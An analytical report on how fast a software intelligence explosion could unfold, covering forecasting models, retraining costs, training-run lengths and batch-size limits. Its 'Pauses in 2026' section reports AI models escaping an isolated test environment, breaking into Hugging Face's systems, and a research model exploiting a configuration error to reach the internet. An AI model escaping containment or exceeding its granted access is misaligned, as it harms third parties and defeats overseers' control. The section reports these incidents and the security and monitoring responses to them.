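But a measure can also go to infinity for uninteresting reasons. The average time a system works before making a mistake becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%, even if the system is otherwise unremarkable. Ord compares this to a singularity in physics that disappears under a different choice of coordinates. He thinks much the same is true of the widely cited time horizon, which the AI testing organisation METR uses to measure the length of tasks that AI can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's test, but it might still learn slowly from new experience or lack originality.

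Effective compute may have a similar weakness. AI developers have made much of their recent progress by training models on problems whose answers a program can check. With unlimited effective compute, a model might solve every such problem and still do badly on problems whose answers can't be scored reliably. An explosion in efficiency could therefore end without producing a system better than people at everything.

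### The expected phases

Ord expects generation times to stop shrinking before capability reaches its limit. He thinks very short loops are unlikely to sustain an explosion by themselves, because each one improves only a small part of what makes AI good at research. For example, an AI agent could redesign the software around itself every few seconds, but the gains would soon run out if the underlying model never changed.

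This leads to the phases described earlier: growth at the pace of human research, acceleration, a faster exponential at machine speed, and a plateau. The machine-speed exponential requires each generation to improve capability by about the same proportion, which Ord judges to be the case but has not measured.

The squaring chain would keep accelerating even if every generation took the same amount of time. If each generation brought a smaller proportional gain than the last, growth would slow well before reaching any ceiling.

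The height of the plateau is just as uncertain. Capability might stop rising because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, or because the AI that started the process had a defect its successors never overcame. Ord warns against assuming that every intelligence explosion would end in something close to a perfect reasoner.

### Why a record of past generations can't settle it

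The Zeno condition applies to an endless series, but any real record is finite. In the earlier example, ten generations take 293 days if the nth lasts 100/n days and 290 days if it lasts 100/n^1.01. Nobody could measure generation times well enough to tell these apart, yet only the second chain has a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes more broadly that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no finite set of measurements can confirm or rule out a singularity. Slow growth in one period can be followed by much faster growth later, and rapid growth can stop. Ord would still count accelerating returns as limited evidence for an explosion.

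Distinguishing steady exponential growth from accelerating growth is easier, but it can also take a long time. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement as it happens and knows the initial pace and the exact rate of acceleration to test for. If each improvement adds 1%, the observer needs 130 of them to decide with a 5% chance of error. With the same illustrative numbers as before, that takes 6.6 months on average and leaves ten months before the singularity. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs only nine, but they take 17.3 months and leave less than two months. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily slight, no fixed number of observations is enough. Real observers would do worse, because they see only occasional model releases and don't know the rates in advance.

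Even if we knew a singularity would happen, we would know little about when. Li and colleagues use an illustrative distribution for r, with 90% of the probability between 0.73 and 2.09. When r is above 1, the continuous model reaches infinity in a median of 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years. The long times come from values of r only slightly above 1.

We have to learn how short a generation of AI can be, and how much one generation adds, from engineering and the record of real training runs, because the mathematics doesn't determine either. AI companies hold most of the relevant data, so Ord proposes that leading laboratories report their generation times. If a company's generations fell from twelve months to three and then stayed there for several models, that would suggest a floor, at least for its current methods. If they fell from twelve months to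 six and then to three, no one could infer a singularity, but regulators would know that they might have only six weeks to examine the next model before its successor arrived.

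## Simulations that add retraining to AI-driven research

In a Forethought research note on retraining, Tom Davidson estimated how much the time spent on training runs would slow a software intelligence explosion. The explosion takes about 20% longer according to a short theoretical argument, and about three times as long in a spreadsheet model. The estimates differ mostly because they assume different lengths for training runs at the point when AI takes over the research.

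### One extra doubling

Let N be the number of times software has to double before the pace of software progress doubles. A lower N means faster acceleration. Davidson roughly estimates that N = 5 once AI has automated all AI research, but he thinks it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10. These figures leave out retraining, so they assume that every improvement helps the AI researchers as soon as they find it.

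If improvements also have to go through a training run, doubling the overall pace requires halving both research time and training time. Five doublings of software are enough to double the speed of research. A sixth can halve the training time if developers use it to train an equally capable model with half the compute. So N rises from 5 to 6.

We can check the 20% with a geometric series. Each doubling takes 2^(−1/N) times as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take 1 / (1 − 2^(−1/N)) times as long as the first:

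| N without retraining | Total time, in first doublings | Total time with N + 1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.9 | 16.4 | 10% |
| 5 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 19% |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 42% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 71% |

Retraining therefore lengthens takeoff by a larger proportion when takeoff would otherwise be very fast. At N = 1, which Davidson calls very aggressive, an explosion whose first doubling took a month would last 3.4 months with retraining instead of two.

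The argument also implies that, with N raised from 5 to 6, training time halves every six doublings of software. If developers trained a new model after every doubling, the ratio q of each run's length to the previous run's would be 0.89. If they trained one only after every six doublings, q would be 0.5. The argument assumes that nothing stops runs from getting shorter. It also assumes that the first doubling takes no longer with retraining than without it, and this assumption matters a great deal.

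### The spreadsheet model

Davidson's spreadsheet begins when a developer has just trained the first AI that can do all AI research, using 10^29 FLOP over 100 days. The developer then splits the same computing power evenly between running AI researchers, which look for better algorithms, and training the model further. As the algorithms improve, each operation of further training adds more effective compute. The AI researchers' productivity rises in proportion to the total effective compute used to train the model, so they find better algorithms faster.

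A second spreadsheet leaves out retraining, and better algorithms make the AI researchers more productive at once. Both versions start at the same pace, with software doubling roughly every month, which Davidson took to be about ten times faster than in 2025. Both stop when capability goes to infinity. Forethought gives these results, in months:

| N | No retraining | Retraining, 100-day first run | Retraining, 30-day first run |
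|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the software intelligence explosion last 3.2 to 3.5 times as long if the first training run takes 100 days, and 2 to 2.5 times as long if it takes 30 days. Davidson concludes that the explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already become shorter or developers can gain a lot from improvements that need no retraining. He doesn't model those improvements.

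### Why the two estimates differ

In the theoretical argument, training runs get shorter as research speeds up, even before AI has fully automated research. By the time software progress is ten times faster than in 2025, a three-month run has shrunk to about nine days. In the spreadsheet, the run still takes 100 days even though progress is already ten times faster. Davidson thinks the spreadsheet is more realistic if full automation arrives suddenly, and the theoretical argument is more realistic if it arrives gradually and developers shorten their runs along the way.

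This explanation holds up if we try still shorter runs. Two equations are enough to reconstruct the N = 3 case:

dx/dt = e / 60

de/dt = x^1.5 / (2T)

Here x is cumulative research and e is the effective compute that has gone into the model, both relative to their starting levels. T is the length of the first run, and all times are in days. The 60 is Davidson's figure for how long half the computing power would take to double cumulative research at the starting pace. With the original algorithms, half the computing power would need 2T days to repeat the first run. The exponent 1.5 is r, the returns to research, and corresponds to N = 3 when research speed is proportional to AI labour.

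For a 100-day run, these equations reach infinity after about 15 months, close to the spreadsheet's 16. They take 8.7 months for a 30-day run, 5.3 for a 10-day run, and 3.9 without retraining. A 10-day first run therefore makes the explosion about a third longer, compared with 30% in the theoretical argument when N rises from 3 to 4. The slowdown is this small partly because the model is trained for much longer, receiving another eight times the physical compute of its first run by the end. Even so, the two methods roughly agree when they start from similar training times.

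### Training from scratch

In the spreadsheet, developers keep training the same model, and all its earlier training continues to count. But a new architecture generally needs a new training run, so in practice much of the earlier training might have to be thrown away. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, made a version in which every model has to be trained from scratch, but Forethought mentions it without giving its results.

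A simple calculation suggests that the time retraining adds depends on how the developer schedules the work. Suppose the developer wants a model with twice the effective compute of the first. With continuous retraining and N = 3, this takes about 80 days. A developer who has to start from scratch could use the whole cluster for 45 days of research, which would make algorithms four times as efficient, and then for a 50-day training run. The new model would be ready on day 96. If the developer instead reserved half the cluster for training and left that half idle until the algorithms were ready, the new model would take 191 days.

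The assumption of continuous retraining is probably too optimistic, though perhaps only by about 20% if the developer can move chips freely between research and training. The calculation also assumes that doubling the compute for AI researchers doubles their output. If extra researchers mostly duplicate each other's work, the first schedule loses some of its advantage.

### How much the endpoint matters

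The time until effective compute becomes infinite is a poor measure of when AI would become dangerous or useful, but in this model most of that time passes before the final surge. In the reconstructed N = 3 case with a 100-day first run, effective compute reaches 13 times its starting level after 200 days, passes 100 times around day 285 and 1,000 times around day 350, and becomes infinite around day 450.

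The gain exceeds a thousandfold only in the last hundred days, the least reliable part of the forecast. The threefold slowdown from retraining doesn't depend on those days, because it can be measured at a hundredfold gain, which would take about 94 days without retraining and three times as long with it.

The note's text gives a 100-fold rise in effective compute after 200 days, but its table shows 1.3 × 10^30 FLOP, which is 13 times the original 10^29. The reconstructed equations match the table at 60, 100 and 200 days, so the text is wrong. The error makes the early explosion look much faster than it is in the model, but it doesn't affect the times to infinity.

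### Replacing infinity with a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, asked a more useful question: how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, might fit into one year? Their simulation starts when AI can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The number of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses to test the systems or consider the legal risks. The equations are

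dS/dt = a R^λ S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α (cC)^(1−α)

L = dS

S is the level of software, L is the AI labour that goes into research, and C is the compute for experiments, which stays constant. R combines L and C into total research input. As before, λ reflects duplicated work and β reflects how quickly improvements get harder to find. The new parameter, α, is the weight of AI labour relative to experiments. The constants a, b, c and d (in the last equation) set the starting pace.

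These equations combine into a rule for how long each doubling of software takes:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

where p is λα and r is λα/β. Including α lowers r, because more AI researchers help less if they have to share a fixed supply of computing for experiments.

The simulation also subtracts a fixed amount from r after every doubling, so that r reaches zero at a ceiling on how good software can become. Davidson and Houlden drew the parameters at random many times from these ranges:

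| Parameter | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of doubling parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the distance to the ceiling is largely a guess. They estimate that the first AI able to automate its own research would need 100 to a million times as much computation to train as a person uses in a lifetime of learning. They add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for ways to learn more efficiently than people do, such as better data and algorithms. The largest past gain they cite is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. Since effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, they treat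 each order of magnitude as a year of progress.

Under the median assumptions, software had been doubling every three months and now progresses eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. Each doubling then takes about 97% as long as the one before. This slight acceleration ends when r falls to 1, a sixth of the way to the ceiling, after software has improved by less than two orders of magnitude. A typical simulation therefore looks much less like an explosion than the spreadsheet does, and most of its speed comes from the initial eightfold speed-up.

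### What the probabilities depend on

Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that the software intelligence explosion compresses at least three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses at least ten years into one. They put the chances of fitting the same amounts into four months at about 40% and 10%. For scale, about three years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

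They attribute half of recent progress to software and half to growing compute. Software alone would therefore have to average six times its recent pace to produce three years of total progress in one year, and 20 times to produce ten years. An initial speed-up drawn from their range has a 60% chance of being at least six and a 17% chance of being at least 20. The simulated results are nearly the same, at 57% and 18%, even though some simulations accelerate after the start and others slow down.

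So the one-year probabilities mostly reflect the assumed range for the initial speed-up. Later acceleration matters more for the four-month probabilities. To make three years of progress in four months, software must average 18 times its recent pace. Only 21% of simulations begin that fast, but 41% reach that pace at some point. The 12% of simulations that fit ten years of progress into four months must average 60 times the recent pace, well above any starting speed in the range.

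### Retraining in the larger model

Davidson and Houlden also ran a version with retraining. Each time the pace of software progress doubles, training time has to halve, so N becomes N + 1, as in the earlier argument. If progress is slowing, developers can afford longer runs, so retraining softens the slowdown as well. Writing u for the exponent p(1/r − 1), the new exponent is

u / (1 + |u|)

(In the paper's printed version, λ appears instead of p in the final formula, and the signs in the preceding steps are inconsistent.)

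For example, with p = 0.3 and r = 2.5, each doubling takes 90% as long as the last instead of 88%. If r is 0.6, it takes 12% longer than the last instead of 15%. The results barely change, as the third column shows:

| Progress compressed | Standard model | With retraining | With gradual automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years into one year | 57% | 57% | 59% |
| At least 3 years into four months | 41% | 41% | 48% |
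| At least 10 years into one year | 18% | 19% | 32% |
| At least 10 years into four months | 12% | 14% | 24% |

Retraining even seems to make the most extreme outcomes slightly more likely, possibly because it slows deceleration. But differences of one or two percentage points mean little, since two of the standard model's probabilities fell by a point when Davidson and Houlden reran it for comparison.

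The effect is also small because the typical simulation accelerates so little. Davidson's N = 5 comes from r = 2.5 and p = 0.3. In the range of r that he and Houlden use, the median of the values above 1 is about 1.9, which gives N = 7. The median of the whole range is 1.2, which gives N = 20, and adding one more doubling to 20 makes little difference.

A much more serious problem is that this version changes only what happens after the start. Davidson and Houlden say that their initial speed-up already accounts for training time, but one of the estimates behind it has no term for the length of a training run. That estimate, a 15-fold speed-up, multiplies a factor of 2.8 for having 30 times as many researchers by a factor of 5.5 for their thinking 30 times as fast. Their other estimates include surveys of AI researchers about how much faster progress would be with abundant AI labour, and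 respondents may or may not have allowed for long training runs.

The simulations assume that training efficiency had been doubling every six months, so at the median eightfold speed-up it would double about every 23 days. By the time a three-month run finished, its methods would be four doublings out of date, or a sixteenth as efficient as the latest ones. Developers could avoid this only if their runs were already much shorter, or if most improvements didn't need a new run.

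If runs are still long, retraining could determine whether three years of progress fit into one. Davidson and Houlden equate three years of progress with a thousandfold rise in effective compute. Under the reconstructed spreadsheet equations, that rise takes about 110 days without retraining if N = 3, and 160 days if N = 4.3. With retraining and a 100-day first run, it takes about 350 and 455 days, respectively. The result that retraining makes almost no difference therefore depends on the assumption that runs have shortened in advance.

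### Other assumptions that change the answer

In the version with gradual automation, shown in the last column of the table, AI speeds up research over five years before taking it over completely. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%. Davidson and Houlden think this is because they used more generous parameters. They raised the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and moved the ceiling three orders of magnitude further away, since this version starts earlier, when more improvements are left to find. This changes the result far more than adding retraining does, at least in the way they added it. They didn't test retraining and gradual automation together, so the table doesn't show how retraining would affect the faster case.

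All these simulations assume that trends continue smoothly. Davidson and Houlden don't model how AI systems would find improvements, or separate progress in pretraining from progress in post-training, so their model doesn't show how much progress would have to wait for a new training run. They describe it as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers. The model is most useful for comparing assumptions, so the starting pace and the length of the first run deserve more attention than the precise shape of the later acceleration.

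Measuring software progress with a single number may also hide a bottleneck. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that if research output depended only on total AI labour, enough first-year computer science students could replace any brilliant researcher. He instead separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. Progress is limited by the tasks that still need people if only efficiency improves, and by having to spread the same compute over more and more tasks if only capability does. A software intelligence explosion requires returns to research above 1 for both capability and efficiency.

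Tadepalli's central estimates of returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide uncertainty about each. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. His model includes the compute for running AI researchers but not the compute for training, so it can't be used to estimate how much retraining would slow them. But if efficiency returns are close to 1, progress would accelerate only gradually even with instant retraining, and the main effect of training time would be to limit the size of the initial speed-up.

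## How long real training runs last and why

In Forethought's spreadsheet, a software intelligence explosion takes much longer if the first training run lasts 100 days instead of 30. The length of training runs when AI takes over the research therefore matters, and so far runs have been getting longer.

### The trend since 2020

In *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, Emberson and Edelman (2025) of Epoch AI estimated that run length grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5), doubling roughly every two years. Their sample was the 38 language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest by training compute at release and had an estimated run length. A separate Epoch AI estimate, which starts in 2018, puts growth at a factor of 1.53 a year.

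Both figures describe the largest models across the industry, not any one developer's chain of training runs. But a developer who trained one new model a year and followed the first trend would have a ratio q of 1.4. The record so far doesn't resemble any of the series with q below 1.

Developers chose to make training runs longer. Epoch estimates that since 2018, the chips used for training have become 1.41 times as fast each year and their number has grown 1.69 times, making clusters about 2.4 times as fast each year. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled each year, effective compute would have grown sevenfold a year with run length constant, and elevenfold with the longer runs developers chose. The trend therefore reflects what developers preferred when people did most of the research, and is only weak evidence about what they would do if models went out of date in weeks.

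The lengths of individual runs are mostly secret. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 chips. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. The length of that run does not seem to be public.

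Microsoft has released enough data on a smaller run, for its MAI-Base-1 model, to roughly estimate how long it lasted. Pretraining on 8,192 chips made useful progress 90% of the time and lost 51 hours to overhead. If those hours are the missing 10%, pretraining took about three weeks. So short runs do happen, though not necessarily at the frontier.

### Why a later start can be better

A longer run isn't always better, even for a developer willing to wait. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), which Epoch has since corrected several times, models a developer who has a fixed sum to spend on chips and must finish a model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives the chips more time to work, but waiting lets the developer buy better chips for the same money.

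Suppose the computing speed that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year. (Earlier, g stood for the efficiency gain per generation.) If the run lasts L years, the developer buys the chips L years before the deadline, when a dollar buys only e^(−gL) times as much speed as it will at the end. The compute the run achieves is therefore proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

The derivative of this is (1 − gL)e^(−gL), which is zero when

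L = 1/g

Extending a run of length L by a small amount d increases the training time by a fraction d/L but lowers chip quality by a fraction gd. The gain exceeds the loss while L is below 1/g.

Better algorithms and growing budgets are further reasons to wait, and their growth rates simply add to g. Sevilla and colleagues use 0.281 for hardware, which corresponds to a doubling every two and a half years. For algorithms they use 0.541, from a 44-fold improvement over seven years, and for budgets 1.03. As corrected to May 2026, the results are:

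| What improves while the developer waits | Can new chips join a run under way? | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | no | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and budget | yes | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | no | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget | yes | 10.2 months |
| Hardware and budget | no | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget | no | 6.5 months |

A growing budget shortens the best length for a run from 3.6 years to 9.1 months if the developer has to buy every chip at the start. If new chips can join later, the developer can spend new money as it arrives and has no reason to delay the run for it, so the best length returns to 3.6 years. Chips that join late still have to run old algorithms, because the model assumes that the developer fixes the algorithms at the start. The best length with all three kinds of progress is therefore 10.2 months, well short of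 1.2 years.

The lowest corrected figure in *The longest training run* is 6.5 months. The paper's conclusion still gives the lowest figure as 2.5 months, and its introduction gives "less than 3 months". Both are left over from a version that greatly overstated how fast budgets were growing.

Emberson and Edelman repeated the calculation with newer estimates, in which algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. As continuous rates, these are 1.10 and 0.30 a year, which add up to 1.40 and give a length of 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2). If runs keep getting 1.4 times as long each year, they will reach that length around May 2027, although the interval is wide (August 2025 to September 2029).

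Emberson and Edelman left budgets out because developers can add chips during a run. A case added to Sevilla and colleagues' page in May 2026 suggests that adding chips doesn't fully remove the effect of budgets on the best run length. With the newer rates for hardware and algorithms and the old rate for budgets, its formula gives a best length of about 6.6 months, which the trend would have reached around the summer of 2026.

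Extending the trend back from May 2027 gives a frontier run of roughly seven months in September 2026, more than twice Forethought's estimate of three months. In the equations that reconstruct Forethought's spreadsheet, with N = 3, a first run of seven months lengthens the explosion from about 15 months to about 21. But the seven-month figure is extrapolated from models whose run lengths were often estimates themselves, so even one disclosed run length would be much stronger evidence.

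### What faster research does to the best length

In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is fixed, so only algorithms improve while a developer waits to start a run. The best length for a run is then the time algorithms take to improve by a factor of e, about 2.7. If algorithms improve threefold per year, that is 10.9 months, compared with 8.6 months if hardware is still improving too. If algorithmic progress becomes ten times faster, the best length falls to about 33 days, and at thirty times faster it falls to 11 days, provided that engineers can make runs that short.

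This supports the assumption behind Forethought's lower estimate that developers will shorten their runs as research speeds up, but it doesn't support shortening them by as much as Forethought does. At ten times the current pace, a three-month run would shrink to about nine days by Forethought's argument. But three months is well below today's optimum, and in Sevilla and colleagues' model it becomes too long only when algorithms improve nearly four times as fast as now. At ten times the current pace, the optimal run in that model is a month.

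Ignoring this advice also sacrifices less effective compute than one might expect. With algorithms improving ten times as fast and chips fixed, a three-month run would achieve a little under half the effective compute of a 33-day run that finished on the same day. Losing a factor of two would matter in a race between companies, but it wouldn't make long runs pointless. Today, a three-month run achieves only about a third less effective compute than a run of the optimal 8.6 months, which may be why developers have been able to deviate from the optimum for years.

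A faster but steady pace of research shortens the optimal training run only once. If progress jumped to ten times today's pace and stayed there, the optimal run would fall from about eleven months to one and then remain at that length, so q would return to 1. For q to stay at 0.5, the pace of algorithmic progress would have to double with every generation. Sevilla and colleagues' model therefore gives no independent reason to expect ever-shorter runs, because runs keep shrinking in it only if research keeps accelerating, which is what a software intelligence explosion already assumes.

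The model leaves out one strong reason for shorter runs. It maximizes effective compute by a given date and doesn't count the benefit of having a trained AI earlier. In a chain of runs, an AI that is finished earlier can start helping with research earlier, so a developer who wanted the fastest chain would probably make each run much shorter than 1/g. For takeoff, 1/g is best read as an upper limit on sensible run length.

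### How well the model describes real decisions

In 2023, a group working with Epoch's researchers tested the model against past training runs. They started with 746 runs, but most had no recorded length, and only 95 remained. The longest took 4,320 hours, or six months, which exceeded the strictest limit the model then gave, 5.4 months, but was within all the other limits.

The group found little sign that developers were making the trade-off in the model. On average, runs used chips that were two and a half years old and gave about half as much computing per dollar as the best chips available. If developers had been choosing between longer runs and better chips, the longer runs in any given year should have used worse chips. This pattern appeared only in 2016, for which there were just four runs.

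Part of the explanation is that new generations of chips arrive only every year or two, so delaying a run by three months usually brings no better chip. Developers can also keep using their chips after a run ends, or rent chips instead of buying them. Under the model, a developer who could rent unlimited chips would do best to wait until the last moment and then rent an enormous cluster, which no one can do in practice. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group that trains language models, said that hardware and software progress were too hard to predict for them to plan runs this way.

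The critics also found that longer runs got much more computing per dollar, and they inferred that developers could have gained by training even longer. This is their weakest argument, because computing per dollar in their data is computing speed per dollar multiplied by the length of the run, so a strong correlation with length is almost guaranteed.

They concluded with more than 95% confidence that the model doesn't describe how developers had chosen run lengths, but thought its limits on run length were still plausible. Epoch largely accepted this distinction in its reply. It said that in practice developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during a run against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. Epoch still expected a limit of about a year to hold as long as hardware and algorithms kept improving at recent rates.

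The reply fits Eth and Davidson's view that developers would hurry if models quickly went out of date. Developers could do this without thinking about 1/g. The critics' data also mostly concern hardware, whereas in a software explosion all the gain from waiting comes from algorithms, which developers can adopt without waiting for a chip factory. So the evidence against the model is fairly strong for the past but weaker for a software explosion.

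### Releases and new pretraining runs

Release dates are a poor guide to run length because a developer can release several models built on the same pretrained one. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) dates GPT-5.5 to 23 April 2026 and describes releases as getting faster. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* indicates that no release between those two had a fully retrained base model. If so, new base models came almost 14 months apart, and GPT-5 and the other releases in between reused older pretraining.

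Those 14 months fit Forethought's estimate that frontier generations take one to two years, but they include much more than training. Transformer attributes the recent scarcity of very large pretraining runs to a lack of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. The timing of GPT-5.5's pretraining is unclear. Reports in March 2026 suggested that it had only just finished, while later analysis of the dates suggested that the training under way in March was reinforcement learning.

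GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September 2026, 133 days after GPT-5.5. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions large investments in pretraining. A new pretraining run is therefore likely, but neither source establishes that Astra started from random weights. Even if it did, the generation time could be much longer than 133 days, because OpenAI may have begun pretraining Astra before finishing GPT-5.5. As in the earlier example of overlapping runs, two parallel chains can double the release rate without shortening either chain.

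Anthropic's release history is harder to interpret because there seems to be no public record of which models began with a new pretraining run. The company released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Opus 4.1 on 5 August and Opus 4.5 on 24 November, 75 and 111 days apart. It released another model in mid-April 2026 and updated its leading model again at the start of September. If each model had its own pretraining run, the runs must have been short or overlapped, but it's at least as likely that several models shared a base model.

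A model can also start helping with research well before its public release. Anthropic decided on 24 February 2026 to use its Mythos model internally, before it had announced that the model existed. The date of internal use is what matters for a chain of training runs, so a regulator who relied on release dates would misjudge both when a generation started and how long it lasted.

### Pauses in 2026

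Training can also take longer because a developer pauses it. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. The company was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

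OpenAI restarted that large run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experimental ones, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It hasn't given a start date for the hold, which lasted longer than the two-week pause. OpenAI had also slowed Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August. The company later said the delays to parts of Astra's development and release lasted several weeks.

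The next pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

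This second pause stopped the company's internal use of its frontier models as well as their reinforcement learning. If AI does most of the research, such a pause delays both the research and the training for a generation, because the models can't work on new methods while their successors wait to train.

The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. That would add about a tenth to a run of nearly nine months, but almost double a run of one month. These are upper estimates of the delay, since OpenAI continued some smaller-scale work and could presumably prepare later runs during the pauses. It is also unclear whether any pretraining stopped, because the company's statements mostly concern reinforcement learning.

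Some of the changes are permanent. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights). Reinforcement learning requires a lot of inference because the model has to attempt every task before training can reward it. On a fixed cluster, monitoring could therefore make such training up to 20% longer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back.

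OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If the time for such a review never shrank, it would lengthen every generation, as fixed research time does. AI could probably prepare much of the documentation faster than people can, but a developer would then be relying on its models to help certify their successors.

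## How far a training run can be shortened

A developer can shorten a training run by doing less arithmetic or using more chips at once. Adding chips works well at first, but each extra chip saves less time than the one before, because the steps of a run must happen in order.

Reducing the amount of arithmetic eventually leads to the same problem. If a developer trains a smaller model on less text but keeps the same cluster, each chip does less work in every step, just as it would if the cluster had grown.

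### Steps and batches

The simplest way to use more chips is to enlarge the batch of text in each training step. Developers measure batches in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read. Each chip uses its share of the batch to compute a gradient, the direction in which to shift the weights, and the chips then average their gradients.

A gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction. A larger batch averages out some of the noise, so the program can safely shift the weights further. Once the estimate is accurate, though, more text hardly improves it. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) used the amount of noise to predict how large a batch is worth using. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, fitted a simple relation between the batch size B and the number of steps a model needs to reach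 a given quality:

steps = a + b/B

Here a is the number of steps the run would need even with unlimited batches, and b is the number of tokens it would need with very small ones. Suppose a is 100,000 and b is 15 trillion, and a run with batches of 30 million tokens takes 100 days. If the developer adds chips in proportion to the batch, so that every step takes the same time, the results are:

| Batch size, in tokens | Steps | Tokens processed | Chips | Length of run |
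|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 600,000 | 18 trillion | 1× | 100 days |
| 150 million | 200,000 | 30 trillion | 5× | 33 days |
| 600 million | 125,000 | 75 trillion | 20× | 21 days |
| 1.5 billion | 110,000 | 165 trillion | 50× | 18 days |

The first fivefold increase in chips saves 67 days. Going from 20 to 50 times the original number saves less than three days, and no number of chips gets the run below 17 days this way.

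The critical batch size is the point at which larger batches start to waste a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues define it as the batch size at which the run needs 20% more tokens than with small batches, which is a batch of 30 million tokens in this example. Under the noise-based formula from 2018, it is the batch size at which each step makes half as much progress as it would with an unlimited batch, which is 150 million tokens. Published figures can therefore differ by a factor of five just because they use different definitions.

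### How large batches can get

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights and found that the critical batch size hardly depended on model size but grew with roughly the square root of the amount of training text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their formula as 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives 17.75 instead of 22.91. For 15 trillion training tokens, the two versions imply critical batches of about 36 million and 28 million tokens. Both figures are long extrapolations, since the longest runs in the experiments used only about 25 billion tokens.

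If the formula holds, cutting the training text tenfold also cuts the critical batch size threefold, so the number of steps falls by a factor of only 3.4. A series of progressively smaller runs would therefore need progressively shorter steps too.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (*Critical Batch Size Revisited*, 2025) measured the critical batch size, the largest batch that does no harm, at different points in a run. They took partly trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights and continued training each for 2 billion tokens with several batch sizes. The critical size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. By starting with small batches and doubling their size twice, they trained the smaller model slightly better than in the original run, in 43% fewer steps.

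The levelling off would make very large runs harder to shorten. If the critical batch size stops growing at 17 million tokens, the number of steps must rise in proportion to the amount of training text, rather than roughly with its square root. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results fit the square-root pattern.

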